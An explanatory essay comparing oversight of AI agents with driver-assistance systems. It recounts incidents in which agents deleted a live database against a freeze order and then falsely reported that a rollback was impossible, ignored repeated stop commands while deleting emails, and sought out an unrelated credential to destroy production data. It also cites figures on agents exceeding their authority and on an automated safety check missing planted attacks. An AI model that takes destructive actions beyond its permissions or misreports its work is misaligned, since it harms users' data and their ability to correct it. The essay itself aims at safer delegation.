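The main lesson from driving carries over well to agents. People check a system less when it usually works, and telling them to pay attention helps only a little. But an agent's user can have safeguards that a driver lacks. The agent can wait for an answer, and the user can often review its work before anyone depends on it and undo some of its mistakes. These safeguards depend on how the agent is set up, and in several well-known accidents the user was relying on one that wasn't there.

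### Who compares agents with cars

Mary Cummings, the expert witness against Tesla in the Miami case, compared driving software with language models in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). She argued that both make statistical guesses based on their training data, so nobody can predict all the ways they will fail. A car may behave differently on the same road when the sun's angle changes, and a chatbot may give a different answer when the user reorders the words of a question. She wanted regulators to limit where companies could use such systems.

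Cummings also saw a big difference: "a language model may give you nonsense, a self-driving car can kill you." That was a fair comparison for the chatbots of 2023, but an agent can take actions based on its wrong output.

A year later Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times columnist, used the research on drivers to warn about automated "co-pilots" for coders and doctors. In her column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*, Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, says automation affects attention "like giving people a sedative". O'Connor suggested that it might be best to move back slightly toward human control until the technology can manage without it. Raffi Krikorian has since extended his complaint about Tesla to inboxes, search results and medical charts.

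Other writers have borrowed the SAE levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted them for agents in 2025. Their Level 4 agent does everything itself in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it in the rest. Conffab's *The Five Levels* (2026) describes a version by Dan Shapiro for companies that use AI to write code. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts a different scale based on the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch. This scale suits agents better, because one click on auto-approve can move a user from approving every action to watching.

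Two differences between AI agents and cars suggest that agents are harder to supervise. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulators can test and certify self-driving vehicles for one activity before anyone uses them, whereas an agent is a general-purpose tool. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, note that earlier research on supervising automation dealt with trained operators of fixed-function machines. Agents' users are mostly ordinary people who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language.

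### How Replit's agent deleted a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using Replit to build an app that would serve as the front end for a database of business contacts. Replit is a platform where an agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days and kept the database on Replit too, according to a Fast Company report quoted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

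Lemkin did supervise the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the eighth day he was complaining of unauthorized changes, overwritten code and made-up data, though he still liked discussing ideas with it. He had also ordered a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his explicit permission. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

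When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and run commands without permission. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible, but he later found that it worked, as he wrote in a post carried by LatestLY. Replit had already documented that rollbacks cover database changes, according to The Stack.

Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that if he had known how often AI systems "lie", he would have challenged what the agent said about the database. The agent's explanation for deleting the data deserves no more trust than those statements. A language model will give a plausible reason for its actions when asked, but Reed and colleagues note that the reason need not be true. Navneet and Chandra (2025), in *Rethinking Autonomy*, worry that words like "panicked" encourage people to think the tool understands things as a human does and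 to give it too much control.

Navneet and Chandra also blame the setup. The agent could reach the live database directly, it had more permissions than it needed, and nobody had to approve critical operations. The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Within days the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and it promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

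Lemkin had seen the agent fail repeatedly, so complacency doesn't explain this accident well. He was more like a Ford owner who assumes that BlueCruise will brake for a stopped car at any speed.

### Two accidents in 2026

Summer Yue's accident looks more like complacency. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. For weeks she had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to sort a small test inbox. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so.

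According to Yue's post in Willison (2026), the real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails. She asked it what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer, and by then it had deleted hundreds of emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her saying that she "got overconfident" because the agent had worked on the test inbox for weeks. Those weeks could not have revealed a problem that appeared only in a very large inbox.

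*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) contrasts Yue's experience with a viral essay by Peter Diamandis, who described waking up to find that his agent had done eight hours of work and booked his travel. In 2016, Musk similarly promised FSD buyers that they would be able to sleep in the back.

On April 24, 2026, another agent did more damage in nine seconds. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It looked for a credential that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that credential to manage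 web addresses and did not know it also allowed deletions.

The volume held both PocketOS's live data and Railway's backups of it. Crane's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked, but no person reviewed the command, and Railway's system ran it without a confirmation step. The next morning, PocketOS's customers, which were car rental businesses, had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By April 27 Railway had recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

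Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. He has an interest in doing so, since PocketOS had left a powerful credential in a file and had no recent backup elsewhere. But Railway evidently agreed with some of his criticism. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

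### Where an agent's user is better off than a driver

Wang and colleagues analyzed 695 reported incidents and concluded that how an agent is deployed, and not only the model, heavily affects what people can see, stop and undo when the agent fails. Agents therefore do have advantages over driving, but a given deployment may lack them.

A driver approaching a stopped car has only a few seconds to react because the car keeps moving, whereas an agent that needs permission can wait overnight for it. But once the agent starts acting, its user may have no more time than a driver. The PocketOS deletion took less than the 10 seconds that Norman thinks a driver needs to work out what has gone wrong. Yue had several minutes but could not use her phone to stop the agent.

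An agent can also stop and ask for help, which a Level 2 car is not required to do, but it first has to recognize that it needs help. At PocketOS, the agent hit a problem that a new employee would probably have taken to the boss, but it looked for another credential instead. A developer can build in a rule for stopping. According to Anthropic, for example, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

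An agent that only produces drafts is much easier to supervise than a car, because the user can read an email before sending it or test a program before releasing it. This advantage disappears when the agent sends the email itself.

Lemkin and Crane both got their data back, whereas nobody can undo a fatal crash. Still, both men thought for a while that the data might be gone for good, and Crane's customers had to manage without it on a busy Saturday. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case that may have ended worse, in which an agent reportedly erased the show's finished season in October 2026. There are also mistakes a backup can't fix, such as publishing a password.

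### Where the user is worse off

Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but a driver doesn't have to worry that it will look for credentials to other systems. An agent might, because it chooses how to reach the user's goal and may take steps the user never considered. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of test runs. The rate in everyday work could be quite different.

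Agents can also produce more than a person has time to read. One developer quoted in *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) was surprised when an agent created 10 files of more than 1,000 lines each. At ten lines a minute, reading them would take about 17 hours.

Tesla drivers know how to drive, but people can use agents for work they have never learned to do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that these people may be unable to oversee that work. For example, someone who can't read code may watch an agent write it and not notice a mistake.

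A driver supervises one car, while an agent's user may have several agents running at once and may not be watching any of them. Anthropic reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has finished code changes ready for review by morning. In the flight-simulator experiment, people missed more of the automation's failures when they had other tasks, and someone supervising ten agents has other tasks too.

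Regulators also have less power over AI agents. NHTSA's investigation led to the Autopilot recall, but the United States has no comparable recall system for agents. Replit and Railway made their changes voluntarily and much faster than Tesla, which announced its recall more than two years after the investigation began. But both companies acted after an angry customer had embarrassed them in public, and they might have responded more slowly to a customer with fewer followers.

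Carmakers must also report crashes, while researchers who study agents rely largely on news reports. Wang and colleagues found that these reports rarely include details such as whether the agent needed approval, so it is hard to learn which settings are most dangerous. Reed and colleagues think oversight after the event will not be enough for autonomous AI. They want regulators to hold developers responsible as well as users, who may not know about risks that arose before they got the product.

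### Comparing the remedies

Companies could give agents plainer names, write prompts that require real attention, replace the user's review with an automated check, or limit what agents can access. The table gives a rough judgment of whether each change would have prevented the three accidents.

| Remedy | Replit | Yue's inbox | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainer product name | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
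| Enforced prompt before any deletion | Probably, if Lemkin read it | Probably, since Yue had wanted to approve each step | Probably, if someone read it |
| Automated check | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Limited access | Yes, with no access to the live database | Yes, with permission only to read email | Yes, with a credential that covered only web addresses |

A plainer name is easy to adopt and reaches every user, and adding "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving" did correct some people's beliefs in the British survey. But it is hard to believe a product name misled Lemkin, Crane or Yue. The names of safeguards may matter more. Lemkin ordered a "freeze" that nothing enforced, and Railway offered "backups" that were deleted along with the data. Crane notes that Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails", and that in December 2025 one of its staff acknowledged a critical bug in its "Plan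 Mode", which was supposed to stop agents from changing anything without approval. Users can trust a safeguard too much because of its name, as drivers can with Autopilot.

The study by Hossain and colleagues gives some experimental support for improving prompts by explaining an action's consequence. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. But people see too many prompts, and most of Anthropic's testers approved even a clearly dangerous command. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes people drifting from approving each action to monitoring a stream of them, and then to reading a summary afterwards. It warns that more human involvement everywhere would make complacency worse. Prompts that take more effort to approve should therefore work best if companies keep them for rare, irreversible actions.

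An automated check does not get bored, and Anthropic says that its check stopped an agent inside the company from shutting down hundreds of processors' worth of training jobs. But Bainbridge's question about who will notice when the alarm stops working still applies. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the check missed 12 percent of artificial attacks, and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were much more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so 7 percent isn't the miss rate in normal use. The user is unlikely to catch what the check misses, though, since Anthropic's testers approved nearly all of the planted commands that it let through.

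*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes showing users how well a model does on the kind of task they are about to delegate, and adding a second model as an auditor when the risk is high. Unlike a general warning about errors, this would tell people what to check. But Gu measures performance by which of two answers people preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Gu also acknowledges that a high score could itself cause over-reliance.

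Limiting access does best in the table because it works even when nobody is paying attention. It resembles the geofencing that the plaintiffs in the Miami case wanted from Tesla. But it makes agents less useful, since an agent that cannot touch a live database can't repair it overnight, and users may loosen restrictions that get in their way. It also doesn't prevent wrong answers, because an agent that can only read a company's accounts can still add them up incorrectly.

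Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because people face more risk as they give up control. Yue's accident supports their argument, since she limited the damage only because she could still switch the agent off.

The main objection to limiting agents' autonomy and keeping a person in charge comes from the history of driving. Google gave up on supervised driving because people did not supervise, and Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with no driver. Keeping a person in charge can also create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where that person is blamed for failures they had little control over. Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their failure types at both low and high autonomy, so reducing autonomy does not rule any of them out.

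Waymo removed the driver only within set areas, and its cars stop and ask for advice when they cannot work out what to do. A general-purpose agent has no such boundary unless someone creates one. Waymo's example therefore supports letting agents work unsupervised on narrow, well-tested jobs, but not on everything that can be done on a computer.

### What to do before delegating a task

People deciding what to delegate to an AI agent can start with how much harm a mistake could do and whether they could undo it. Bret Greenstein, an AI executive at a consulting firm, told Goldman that he would let an agent scan LinkedIn messages or follow the news while he slept, but probably wouldn't let it answer customers.

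A rough calculation can show whether a review is worth your time. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on 1 task in 100 and your review would catch half of these mistakes. If each mistake costs $10,000, a review saves $50 on average (0.01 × 0.5 × $10,000), which is well worth ten minutes. If each costs $100, the review saves 50 cents on average, which probably isn't worth ten minutes.

The next step is to restrict what the agent can reach. A user can give it a copy of the files or read-only access, keep a backup somewhere its credentials don't work, and check the folders it will use for stray passwords. An instruction such as "don't delete anything" is still worth writing, but it does not restrict access. Before starting the agent, the user also needs to know how to stop it and be able to do so from wherever they will be.

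The next step is to test the agent on work whose answer the user already knows, such as last year's expense report. The test should be as large and messy as the real job, unlike Yue's test inbox. Passing a few tests doesn't prove the agent is reliable. By the rule of three, an agent that gets 30 out of 30 tasks right could still fail up to 10 percent of the time. The tests also need repeating when the model changes.

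Finally, where an error would matter, users should check the agent's results against something other than its own account, such as the bank statement for a total or the original document for a quotation. If the agent reports that something is impossible, users should try it themselves, because Lemkin's agent was wrong when it reported that a rollback was impossible.
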